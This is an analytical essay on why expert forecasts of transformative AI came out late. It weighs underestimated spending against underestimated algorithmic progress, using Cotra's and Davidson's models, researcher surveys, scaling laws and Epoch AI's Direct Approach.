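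Changes in the forecast dates give some indirect evidence. The 50% date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, though OpenAI published its compute trend in 2018 and the record training run grew about 47-fold between September 2016 and May 2020. Horowitz and colleagues ran their survey in late 2019, a year and a half after OpenAI's post. The researchers they contacted for the first time held views similar to those of 2016, although forecasts for several nearer milestones had moved earlier. AI Impacts warns that the changed wording makes direct comparison with its own surveys unreliable. Even so, the 2019 date was only one year earlier than the 2016 one, when a looser definition would probably have made it much earlier.

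A steady date doesn't prove neglect either, because someone who correctly expected the growth of compute in 2016 would have had no reason to revise the date. But the 50% date then moved 13 years closer in little more than a year, which is harder to reconcile with correct expectations. The researchers had evidently learned something that changed their forecasts, though they still ranked cheaper computing first among the inputs. It was probably what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do rather than how much compute they used, since OpenAI had not disclosed that figure for GPT-4.

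*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the 2022 and 2023 results, compares researchers' forecasts for 18 narrower tasks, such as particular games or kinds of writing, with those from the 2016 survey. The newer forecasts were later for 15 of them. A general underestimate of compute would not by itself explain why the expected date for all human tasks moved earlier while the dates for most of these tasks moved later.

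### Dates that depend on the wording

Respondents also don't seem to have calculated their dates from trends in inputs. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of them how likely machine intelligence was by certain years, and asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach certain levels. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. Someone working from a projection of compute would have used the same curve to answer either question.

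Asking about occupations made a larger difference. When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in the fourth survey. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the date for all occupations should be close to the date for all tasks, but in the fourth survey the two were still 56 years apart.

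The definition of advanced AI also affected forecasts in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), which surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected a 50% chance of AI able to automate 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance of AI able to automate 99% within 50 years. The analyst's choices add more uncertainty. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that turning the AI Impacts answers into a single curve requires judgments about how to fit each person's answers and how to combine them.

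AI Impacts also asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their area had come since they started working in it, and extended that pace in a straight line to estimate when it would reach human level. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct forecast of machine intelligence. The projection assumed no acceleration, though 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. If researchers had extended their own account of past progress, they would therefore have given somewhat earlier dates, even without knowing anything about budgets.

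A better test would compare individual researchers' answers. If researchers gave late dates because they overlooked compute, those who credited hardware most should have given the earliest dates. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers for 2022, so somebody could check this, although the random assignment of questions limits how many people answered both the hardware and date questions.

### Whether scaling would be enough

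Some researchers may have expected plenty of compute but doubted that it would be enough. In the 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, a poll of natural language processing researchers, about one in six respondents agreed that existing methods, scaled up with the computing and data that could become available this century, would solve practically every important problem in their field. On average, respondents guessed that nearly half of their colleagues would agree.

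The claim assumes a century's growth in compute, so rejecting it cannot come from overlooking that growth. Rejecting it fits better with the weak-link view that knowing the amount of compute does not tell you what AI will be able to do. The claim is strong, though, and someone could reject it and still expect scaling to improve language models a great deal. The sample was also small, at 327 people, or about 5% of the target population of 6,323.

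Language researchers in the poll thought belief in scaling was nearly three times as common as it was. Gwern's description of scaling in 2022 as a minority view was closer to the poll result than their guesses were. An outsider who relied on a typical language researcher for the field's opinion would probably have heard from a sceptic who thought scaling had many supporters.

Doubts of this kind have persisted despite much of the progress since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Just over half (52.4%) thought that human-level general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought they are enough. The sample is small and the question differs from the one in 2022. Still, the researchers answered after years of public argument about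 compute, and about one in five thought such AI already existed, so ignorance of rising budgets is unlikely to explain most of their doubts.

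## The view that algorithms, not spending, were underestimated

The researcher surveys collected predicted dates but not predicted budgets. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model and Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of it included both. They were published for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation concerned with risks from AI. Cotra and Davidson expected spending on training to rise steeply, yet their dates still look late. If ignoring budgets was the main reason forecasts came out late, theirs should have been about right.

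### Cotra's 2020 model

Cotra posted her work in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, she said that by transformative AI she meant software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. She asked when somebody could afford to train it. That happens in the first year when

spending on the run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020 ≥ FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms

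Nobody knew how much computing it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra estimated it from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* summarizes them. The lifetime anchor is the computing a human brain does during childhood. The evolution anchor is the computing done over the course of evolution, from the first animals with neurons to humans.

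Three more anchors assume a model that does as much computing as a brain when it runs, and use experiments on neural networks to estimate how much data it would need. They differ in how much computing the model does for each useful piece of data. Predicting the next word takes very little, but learning to carry out a long plan might take a great deal. The genome anchor bases the model's size on the size of the human genome. Cotra weighted the six anchors, and the resulting distribution gave real probability to anything between 10²⁴ and 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

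She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. After that, growth would slow as spending approached a ceiling of 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, she estimated what companies would pay for a whole project and what share of that would go to the final run. The post also called $1 billion in 2025 too high.

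In *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra expected the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, an efficiency gain of about 30% a year. Her forecast was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The compute part of Cotra's 2020 forecast was about a fifth too low for 2025. She put price-performance at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. With the price halving twice by 2025, a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

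That match resulted from two errors that cancelled out. Her $1 billion spending estimate was 5.6 times too high by the Metaculus figure, and in 2022 she concluded that her starting estimate of price-performance had been nearly ten times too low. But her estimate of FLOP, the quantity that matters for training a model, was right.

Her spending path after 2025, which reaches $5.7 billion in 2030, is harder to judge. If the cost of the most expensive known run, about $400 million in July 2026, keeps doubling every year, it will reach $6.4 billion by July 2030. At the faster growth rate that Cottier and colleagues estimated, it would reach about $13 billion.

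### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the measure the XPT later used, had halved every 16 months. They also reported that the running time of software for a standard set of optimization problems had halved every 13 months over 21 years. An older study of six other fields by Katja Grace suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

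She then lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on beating AlexNet, but nobody had a transformative model to improve, so gains would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She added that some readers would reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

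Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks the AlexNet comparison misled her because the task was easy by 2019. He cites later research in which the measured speed of algorithmic progress differs tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

A simplified version of her model shows how much the 30% matters. It assumes that transformative AI needs a single, definite amount of compute, set at about 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms so that her own inputs reach it in 2052. The table gives the results for other inputs, assuming that US output was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year.

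| Change to Cotra's inputs | Year the training run becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2052 |
| Spending grows 2.4-fold a year after 2025, up to 1% of US output | 2051 |
| Algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year, as Hernandez and Brown found | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 2034 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year until the total gain reaches 5 OOM | 2042 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold and spending 2.4-fold a year | 2032 |

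In Cotra's model, faster spending growth brings the forecast date forward by only one year, because spending gets close to its ceiling by 2040 anyway and faster growth only moves that to 2031. Algorithmic gains keep compounding. If she had used the rate of algorithmic progress in her main source, her date would have been ten years earlier.

The row with a limit of 5 OOM matters because Cotra limited the total gain from algorithms to about that much for the evolution anchor. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would reach that limit by 2031. Correcting only her growth rate, and not the limit, would still have given a forecast in the 2040s.

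Cotra also used a single number for each of these rates. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected in 2022 that her final distribution therefore left out much of the real uncertainty. But its author thought the true dates were probably later. He gave an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic, and suggested similar caution about anything that depends on hardware, possibly including algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn also objected to the single values. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data.

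### How much of the gap was algorithms?

In his 2026 review, Alexander blamed algorithms and called the forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar close. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it really grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms grew 3.0-fold instead of 1.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale that gives

whole gap: ln(10.7/3.6) = 1.09
algorithms: ln(3.0/1.3) = 0.84

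so algorithms account for 77% of the gap.

The 3.6 is probably a slip, however, because Alexander gives the same number for the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured. He multiplies that growth by 3.0 to get 10.7. John Crox's review, which supplied the data, put the expected growth at about 2.5-fold. With that figure and Alexander's 10.7, the share due to algorithms falls to 58%.

Crox's 2.5 follows from the settings of Davidson's model. Davidson assumed that world output grew 3% a year, the share of it spent on AI-relevant chips grew 19%, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run grew about 55%. Together these make spending grow 1.9-fold a year. He also assumed that research effort on algorithms grew 18% a year plus population growth, and that each doubling of effort yielded 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grew about 1.25-fold a year. Multiplying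 spending growth by efficiency growth gives 2.4, and slow gains in price-performance account for the rest.

Crox puts actual growth at 12-fold and Alexander puts it at 10.7-fold. They differ because Crox used direct measurements of training compute, which show growth of at least fourfold a year, while Alexander multiplied separate trends in spending, prices and the length of runs, which gives 3.6-fold. The next table breaks down the gap between 2.5 and 12. The two figures for FLOP per dollar are rough because they are what remains after dividing out the other inputs.

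| Input | Davidson's growth per year | Growth in Crox's update | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.9× | 2.5× | 18% |
| FLOP per dollar, including longer runs | 1.06× | 1.6× | 26% |
| Algorithms | 1.25× | 3.0× | 56% |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 12× | 100% |

Alexander is therefore right that algorithms were the largest error and that spending was a small one. He is less right about FLOP per dollar in Davidson's case, though Cotra's assumption of 1.32-fold growth was close to the 1.35-fold that Epoch AI measured. Algorithms also account for a much larger share of Cotra's error than of Davidson's. Up to 2025, her estimate of physical compute was about 0.1 orders of magnitude too low and her estimate of algorithmic gains was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, which puts the algorithmic share of her error at about 95%.

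Davidson's spending error would have grown with time. He capped the largest training run at 10% of the world's AI chips, a limit that applies in his model from about 2029. After that, physical compute grows only about 25% a year until investors recognize AI's potential.

### From 2040 to 2030

Davidson's original settings put full automation of the economy around 2040. Crox's revised estimate averaged 2030, with a central scenario of 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI's numbers, to which Alexander attributes the change, moved the date only to late 2034 on their own.

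The rest came from a lower estimate of how much compute full automation needs. Davidson had assumed that it would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and that effective compute must grow by 2 orders of magnitude for AI to go from automating 1% of tasks to 20%, and by another 4 to reach 100%. Crox judged that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that their training had used around 10²⁷ effective FLOP. From that starting point, he calculated that full automation would need 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost 4 orders of magnitude below Davidson's figure.

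That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, more than all the corrections to growth rates combined. Crox called it the more debatable of the two. He supported the 2.5% with tests in which AI agents did about as well on research engineering tasks as people given a few hours, but he thought any value from 1% to 10% was reasonable. Alexander's claim that one badly estimated parameter spoiled the forecast therefore fits Cotra's model better than it fits Crox's recalculation.

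### How fast do algorithms improve?

Davidson's error looks larger or smaller depending on which estimate of algorithmic progress one believes. Several recent ones agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (LLM stands for large language model) collects three of them:

| Source | Estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Compute needed halves about every 8 months | 2.8× |
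| Dario Amodei, 2025 | A guess, "maybe ~4x/year" | 4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Falling prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware | 3× |

These estimates measure somewhat different things. Epoch AI's estimate concerns the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, while Gundlach and colleagues infer efficiency from what customers pay to use a model. Amodei can see Anthropic's unpublished methods, but he was guessing.

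The uncertainty within a single study is also large. Ho and colleagues considered a halving every 5 to 14 months plausible, which means growth of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Algorithms would account for 35% of Davidson's shortfall at the slow end, less than hardware and spending together, and 68% at the fast end.

Even growth of 1.8-fold a year is well above the 30% a year that Cotra assumed, so her figure was too low on any of these estimates. But forecasters in 2020 had only a few measurements, mostly from image classifiers, and she could not have overlooked the later ones. This excuse was weaker by 2022. When she revised her forecast that summer, a reader asked whether she still expected efficiency to double only every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it was doubling every year.

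### Cotra's own revision

By August 2022, before ChatGPT and most of these measurements, Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. If her earlier forecast was wrong because she underestimated algorithmic progress, we would expect her to have raised that estimate, but she gave other reasons for the change.

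Mainly, she had set the bar too high by picturing a system able to do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because AI would then improve itself until it could do the rest. A system that only writes and tests code also has less need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, which had been her main reason for expecting expensive training. She gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough.

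Lower on the list, she admitted that she had treated progress in hardware and algorithms as fixed trends, although profitable AI would attract more research investment and speed up both. This comes closest to Alexander's diagnosis, but it is a reason to expect faster progress later and doesn't correct her measurement of past progress. She also cited the continued success of scaling, test scores that had risen faster than forecasters predicted, and the error in her 2020 price estimate. At the growth rates in her original model, that tenfold error amounts to only about two and a half years.

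Cotra shortened her forecast by more than a decade, mostly because she changed her view of what AI had to do. She warned that social incentives might have affected her judgement. People might think a large revision meant she had been unreasonable before, which encouraged her to make a small one, but most of her friends already expected AI soon, which encouraged her to revise further.

### Algorithmic progress as something money buys

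The attribution so far treats algorithms and compute as separate inputs. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what follows if compute is the main thing that limits this research. They write

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the algorithmic multiplier on training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. The first term allows for ideas becoming harder to find as A rises. After a while, growth in A settles at

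growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If compute for experiments grows half as fast, so do algorithms.

We can apply this equation to Davidson's shortfall if we assume that experimental compute grows as fast as training compute. In Crox's figures, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so λ/β = ln 3 / ln 4 = 0.79. Davidson expected compute to grow about twofold a year, which implies algorithmic progress of 2^0.79, or 1.7-fold a year. He assumed 1.25-fold, which was too low even for his own compute forecast. On this account, though, most of the gap between 1.25 and 3.0 comes from his underestimate of compute growth, and the share of his total shortfall due to algorithms alone falls from 56% to 21%.

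This would support much of the neglect hypothesis, in a different form. Cotra, Davidson and the organizers of the 2022 tournament all modelled the cost of the largest training run. Epoch AI has found that final runs use only a minority of the compute that companies devote to research and development. By its estimate, GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent around $7 billion on compute in total in 2024. A forecaster could predict the cost of the largest run exactly and still miss most of the budget that was paying for better algorithms.

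Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption behind the equation contestable, and they adopted it partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. The equation leaves out researchers, but an appendix adds human labour as a second input. In that version, if the number of researchers would have grown anyway, slower growth in compute holds back progress less. The assumption also rules out AI systems speeding up research through better reasoning on the same chips, which Davidson's model allows.

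Whitfill and colleagues also tested whether better algorithms act as a multiplier on compute. They used the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which used the same algorithms throughout, and estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation. The result supports treating algorithms as a multiplier, and they used it to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. But it doesn't show whether experimental compute produced those algorithms, and they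 do not consider it decisive.

If they are right, slower spending would delay AI in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer new ideas. Using OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028, they find that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

### Doubts about the compute requirement

Other critics think Alexander blames the wrong part of Cotra's forecast. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to his review, argues that Cotra never had a sound way to estimate the compute that transformative AI needs. A rough estimate can tolerate inputs that are each off by a factor of about two, since five such errors usually combine to a factor of four or five, but it doesn't work if one input has no connection to the thing being estimated.

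The reply's example is the evolution anchor, where over 90% of the computing took place in nematodes, a kind of tiny worm. According to the reply, there is no reason why the nervous systems of individual worms should indicate how much computing it takes to build a mind, and the presence of such an anchor casts doubt on the others.

Alexander argues that the anchors at the two extremes cancel out, and that Cotra's dates hardly change if we keep only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. He also notes that Cotra's model spans about twelve orders of magnitude, so a factor of ten either way makes little difference. This defence is fair for small errors, but it does not cover an error of almost four orders of magnitude, the size of Crox's revision to Davidson's figure, which moved the forecast date eight years earlier.

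The reply also credits part of recent progress to test-time compute, the computing a model uses to reason before it answers. GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last, and the reply argues that longer reasoning made up the difference. Neither Cotra's training budget nor her rate of algorithmic progress accounted for this. One commenter answered that test-time compute gave a single boost worth about two years, because a model that reasons for long enough costs more than hiring a person. Alexander likewise thinks the effect was too small to explain Cotra's error.

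Part of this dispute has no answer yet, because nobody has trained a system that automates the economy. So far, we can check only the forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms against what happened. When Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, he is comparing it with newer forecasts. Crox's estimate of 2 × 10³² FLOP depends on his guess that the AI of late 2024 could do 2.5% of research tasks, and he acknowledges that the share might have been anywhere from 0.25% to 15%.

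## Whether correct compute figures would have predicted the milestones

Crox's revised date depends on a guess about what AI can do with a given amount of compute, as does every forecast based on compute. We can test such guesses by supposing that a forecaster in spring 2022 knows the published research of the time and learns that in March 2023 OpenAI will release a model trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. What should the forecaster predict?

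### From compute to error on text

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Their error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of training compute C:

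L = (C₀/C)^0.05

In the 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. GPT-4 used 68 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the formula predicts a 19% lower loss. But Kaplan and colleagues noticed that the formula must eventually contradict their own results on limited data, at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-4 used 24 times that, so a forecaster who had only the formula would have been using it beyond the point where they expected it to fail.

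In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and fitted the type of formula that Ho and colleagues later used to measure algorithmic progress:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow about equally, and tested this by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and saw more than four times as much text, for roughly the same compute. The formula gives

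Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens): 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993
Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens): 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.937

Gopher's data term (0.251) is larger than Chinchilla's two terms combined (0.247). By this formula, no model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could have matched Chinchilla's loss, however large it was. To predict the loss, a forecaster therefore needs to know both the total compute and how the developer will divide it between model size and data.

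The formula predicts a loss of 1.829 for GPT-4's compute if it is divided optimally, with about 163 billion parameters and 21 trillion training tokens. At that loss, the typical probability of the right token is 16.1%, up from 14.4% for Chinchilla. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's actual division.

Both formulas forecast how well a model predicts text, and neither includes exam scores. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide large changes in what models can do, just as steady economic growth does not show which technologies produced it.

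### An MMLU score from GPT-4's compute

After predicting a model's loss, the forecaster still has to convert it into a test score. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam used in the 2022 tournament, is a good test case because Hoffmann and colleagues list scores for three models: 43.9% for GPT-3, 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Random guessing would score 25%.

DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla on nearly the same mixture of text, so they make the fairest pair. Between them the loss fell by 0.057 and the score rose by 7.6 points, which is 134 points per unit of loss. The loss we calculated for GPT-4's compute is 0.108 below Chinchilla's, so a straight line gives

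67.6 + 0.108 × 134 = 82.1%

OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4. The table compares this projection with alternatives, including an S-shaped curve that stays between 25% and 100%.

| Basis of the forecast | Projected MMLU score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 73 forecasters in 2021, for June 2023 | 63.4% | 23.0 points too low |
| No improvement on Chinchilla | 67.6% | 18.8 points too low |
| GPT-4's compute, straight line through Gopher and Chinchilla | 82.1% | 4.3 points too low |
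| GPT-4's compute, S-curve through Gopher and Chinchilla | 80.6% | 5.8 points too low |
| GPT-4's compute, straight line through GPT-3 and Chinchilla | 107% | impossible score |
| GPT-4's compute, S-curve through GPT-3 and Chinchilla | 94.4% | 8.0 points too high |

A forecaster who knew GPT-4's compute and used the Gopher and Chinchilla pair would have predicted roughly 70% to 77% of the gap between Chinchilla's score and GPT-4's. This is good evidence that compute figures were useful for forecasting.

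But two models are too few to give a reliable curve, and the pairs that include GPT-3 give much higher answers. The formula puts GPT-3's loss only 0.009 above Gopher's, though their MMLU scores are 16 points apart. Much of this mismatch may arise because OpenAI and DeepMind used different training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same.

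The forecaster also had to guess how OpenAI would divide its compute between model size and training data. If we scale up Gopher in the proportions that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, the straight line gives 72.5% for the same number of FLOP, which is 14 points too low.

The median answers of the tournament's superforecasters on spending and chip prices implied slightly more training compute for 2024 than GPT-4 used. The same straight line gives an MMLU score of about 83% for that much compute, yet they gave only a 7.2% probability to what actually happened. Nobody had to combine those answers, and the record may have come from a model with more compute than GPT-4, but a low compute forecast still cannot account for most of this miss.

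Correct compute figures would have helped forecasters even less with MATH, the test on which Minerva sharply raised the record in 2022. Google made Minerva by further training its existing model PaLM on mathematical and scientific text. The compute used in the largest training run had hardly changed.

### How far test scores can be extrapolated

The MMLU projection might have come close by luck, so other extrapolations are a useful check. In 2020 *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used results from eight models of different sizes to project the scores of larger ones on several tests. A similar exercise in 2023 compared GPT-4 with curves fitted to the results of GPT-3 and PaLM. GPT-4 did better than expected on one school science test, worse on two tests of reading and common sense, and as expected on a fourth test. On average, it matched the trend.

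David Owen of Epoch AI ran a broader test in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). Using eleven model designs whose training compute spanned five orders of magnitude, he fitted curves to the smaller models and used them to predict the larger models' scores. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points for a combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. MMLU averages scores across 57 subjects, so an error of 4 to 6 points over a 36-fold increase is about as small as his results would lead us to expect.

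A model's average error across many tasks can be predictable even when its performance on individual tasks isn't. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.05%, in relative terms, from models that used 20 times less compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that average and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. As models grew, scores on the other tasks fell, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

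Small changes to an experiment could also change the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved steadily as loss fell in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. One difference was that the second group gave the models fewer answers to choose from. Lourie and colleagues relied on models that others had trained, and they think better methods might make scaling more regular. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) have since reduced the average prediction error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%. They trained a neural network to extrapolate each task's earlier scores, so their method still can't make predictions for a task without such scores.

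How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) held out the largest models and predicted their results from models trained with less compute. On the benchmark tested, the forecasts were useful only when the largest model used for fitting had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years. A forecaster in 2022 who knew exactly how compute would grow could therefore have extrapolated scores to about 2025, but would have had little basis for extrapolating to 2030.

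### Abilities that appear abruptly

Extrapolation fails most plainly when small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of cases, including these:

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which scores rose above chance (FLOP) |
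|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same | LaMDA, a Google model | about 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA needed about four times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, so an ability has no fixed compute threshold that a forecaster could look up. The last row also shows how experts can misread a lack of improvement. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training method might be at fault. PaLM kept the same basic design, used eight times as much compute, and succeeded.

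Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers score the test. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so steady improvement on individual tokens looks like a sudden jump in the score.

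Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this. On six tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they also saw jumps on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) then compared MMLU's right-or-wrong marking with two continuous measures, one of which was the probability a model gives to the correct choice. All three measures improved abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them.

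The dispute matters less than it might seem for predicting when a milestone will be reached, because milestones, such as winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, are usually all-or-nothing. A smoother measure helps only if researchers were already tracking it and knew what level the milestone required. Wei and colleagues found that they could not use the loss on their six tasks to predict where the jumps would occur.

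Earlier, nobody was measuring the relevant abilities. Epoch AI reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do. It doesn't mention answering questions, writing programs, generating images or doing mathematics. Someone in 2016 who knew the compute used in every training run up to 2025 would have had no performance curves to extrapolate for these abilities.

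### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI tried to work around the missing curves with a model called the Direct Approach, which goes straight from loss to transformative AI. Epoch assumed that AI would be transformative if it could produce work, such as scientific papers, that people cannot distinguish from an expert's, and estimated how much compute that would take.

Imagine an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely a human and the AI model are to write each next token. As the judge reads human text, each token adds evidence equal on average to L − E, the model's loss minus the lowest possible loss (1.69 in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues). A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 units of evidence. Real people are slower, and Epoch AI's middle estimate is that they need 53 times as many tokens. So

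tokens a human judge needs = 53 × 2.2/(L − E)

Epoch AI's staff guessed that transformative AI would have to fool a judge for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a midpoint of about 21,000 on a logarithmic scale. At the midpoint L − E must fall to 0.0055, which is 25 times smaller than the 0.139 we calculated for GPT-4. If developers divide compute in the best way, L − E is proportional to C^(−0.154), so the requirement is

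2.1 × 10²⁵ × 25^(1/0.154) ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI regards such figures as soft upper limits, because there may be cheaper ways to automate reasoning than imitating human text almost perfectly. It therefore moves the whole estimate closer to 10²⁵ FLOP, which in this simplified calculation brings the requirement down to about 5 × 10³¹. (Epoch AI's description also prints 306 in place of the 406.4 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Using the smaller number would lower the requirement before that adjustment by a factor of about 2.3.)

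The rest of the model resembles Cotra's. It finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement, and repeats this many times with different values for every uncertain quantity. The share of runs that exceed the requirement by a given year is the probability for that year.

The compute requirement is far less certain than the inputs. Going from 2,000 tokens to 222,000 multiplies the compute needed by about 10¹³, or by 10⁹·⁵ after Epoch AI's adjustment, while ten years of fivefold annual growth multiplies training compute by only about 10⁷. A staff poll therefore affects the date more than a decade of correct compute figures does. Epoch AI also says that the model's results are not its overall view.

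### The tournament's forecasts in the model

Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with those of the XPT participants and ran the model again.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run at the start | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Growth in spending per year | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
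| Algorithmic progress per year (OOM) | 0.21 to 0.65 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.2 |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2052 | 2065 |
| Probability by 2070, from the model | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Probability by 2070, asked directly | | 16% | 3.75% |

The superforecasters' inputs delay the model's median by 29 years. Their estimates of spending growth caused the largest part of the delay, closely followed by their estimates of algorithmic progress. Anyone who already believed the model but used these inputs would have made a serious error, as the neglect view predicts.

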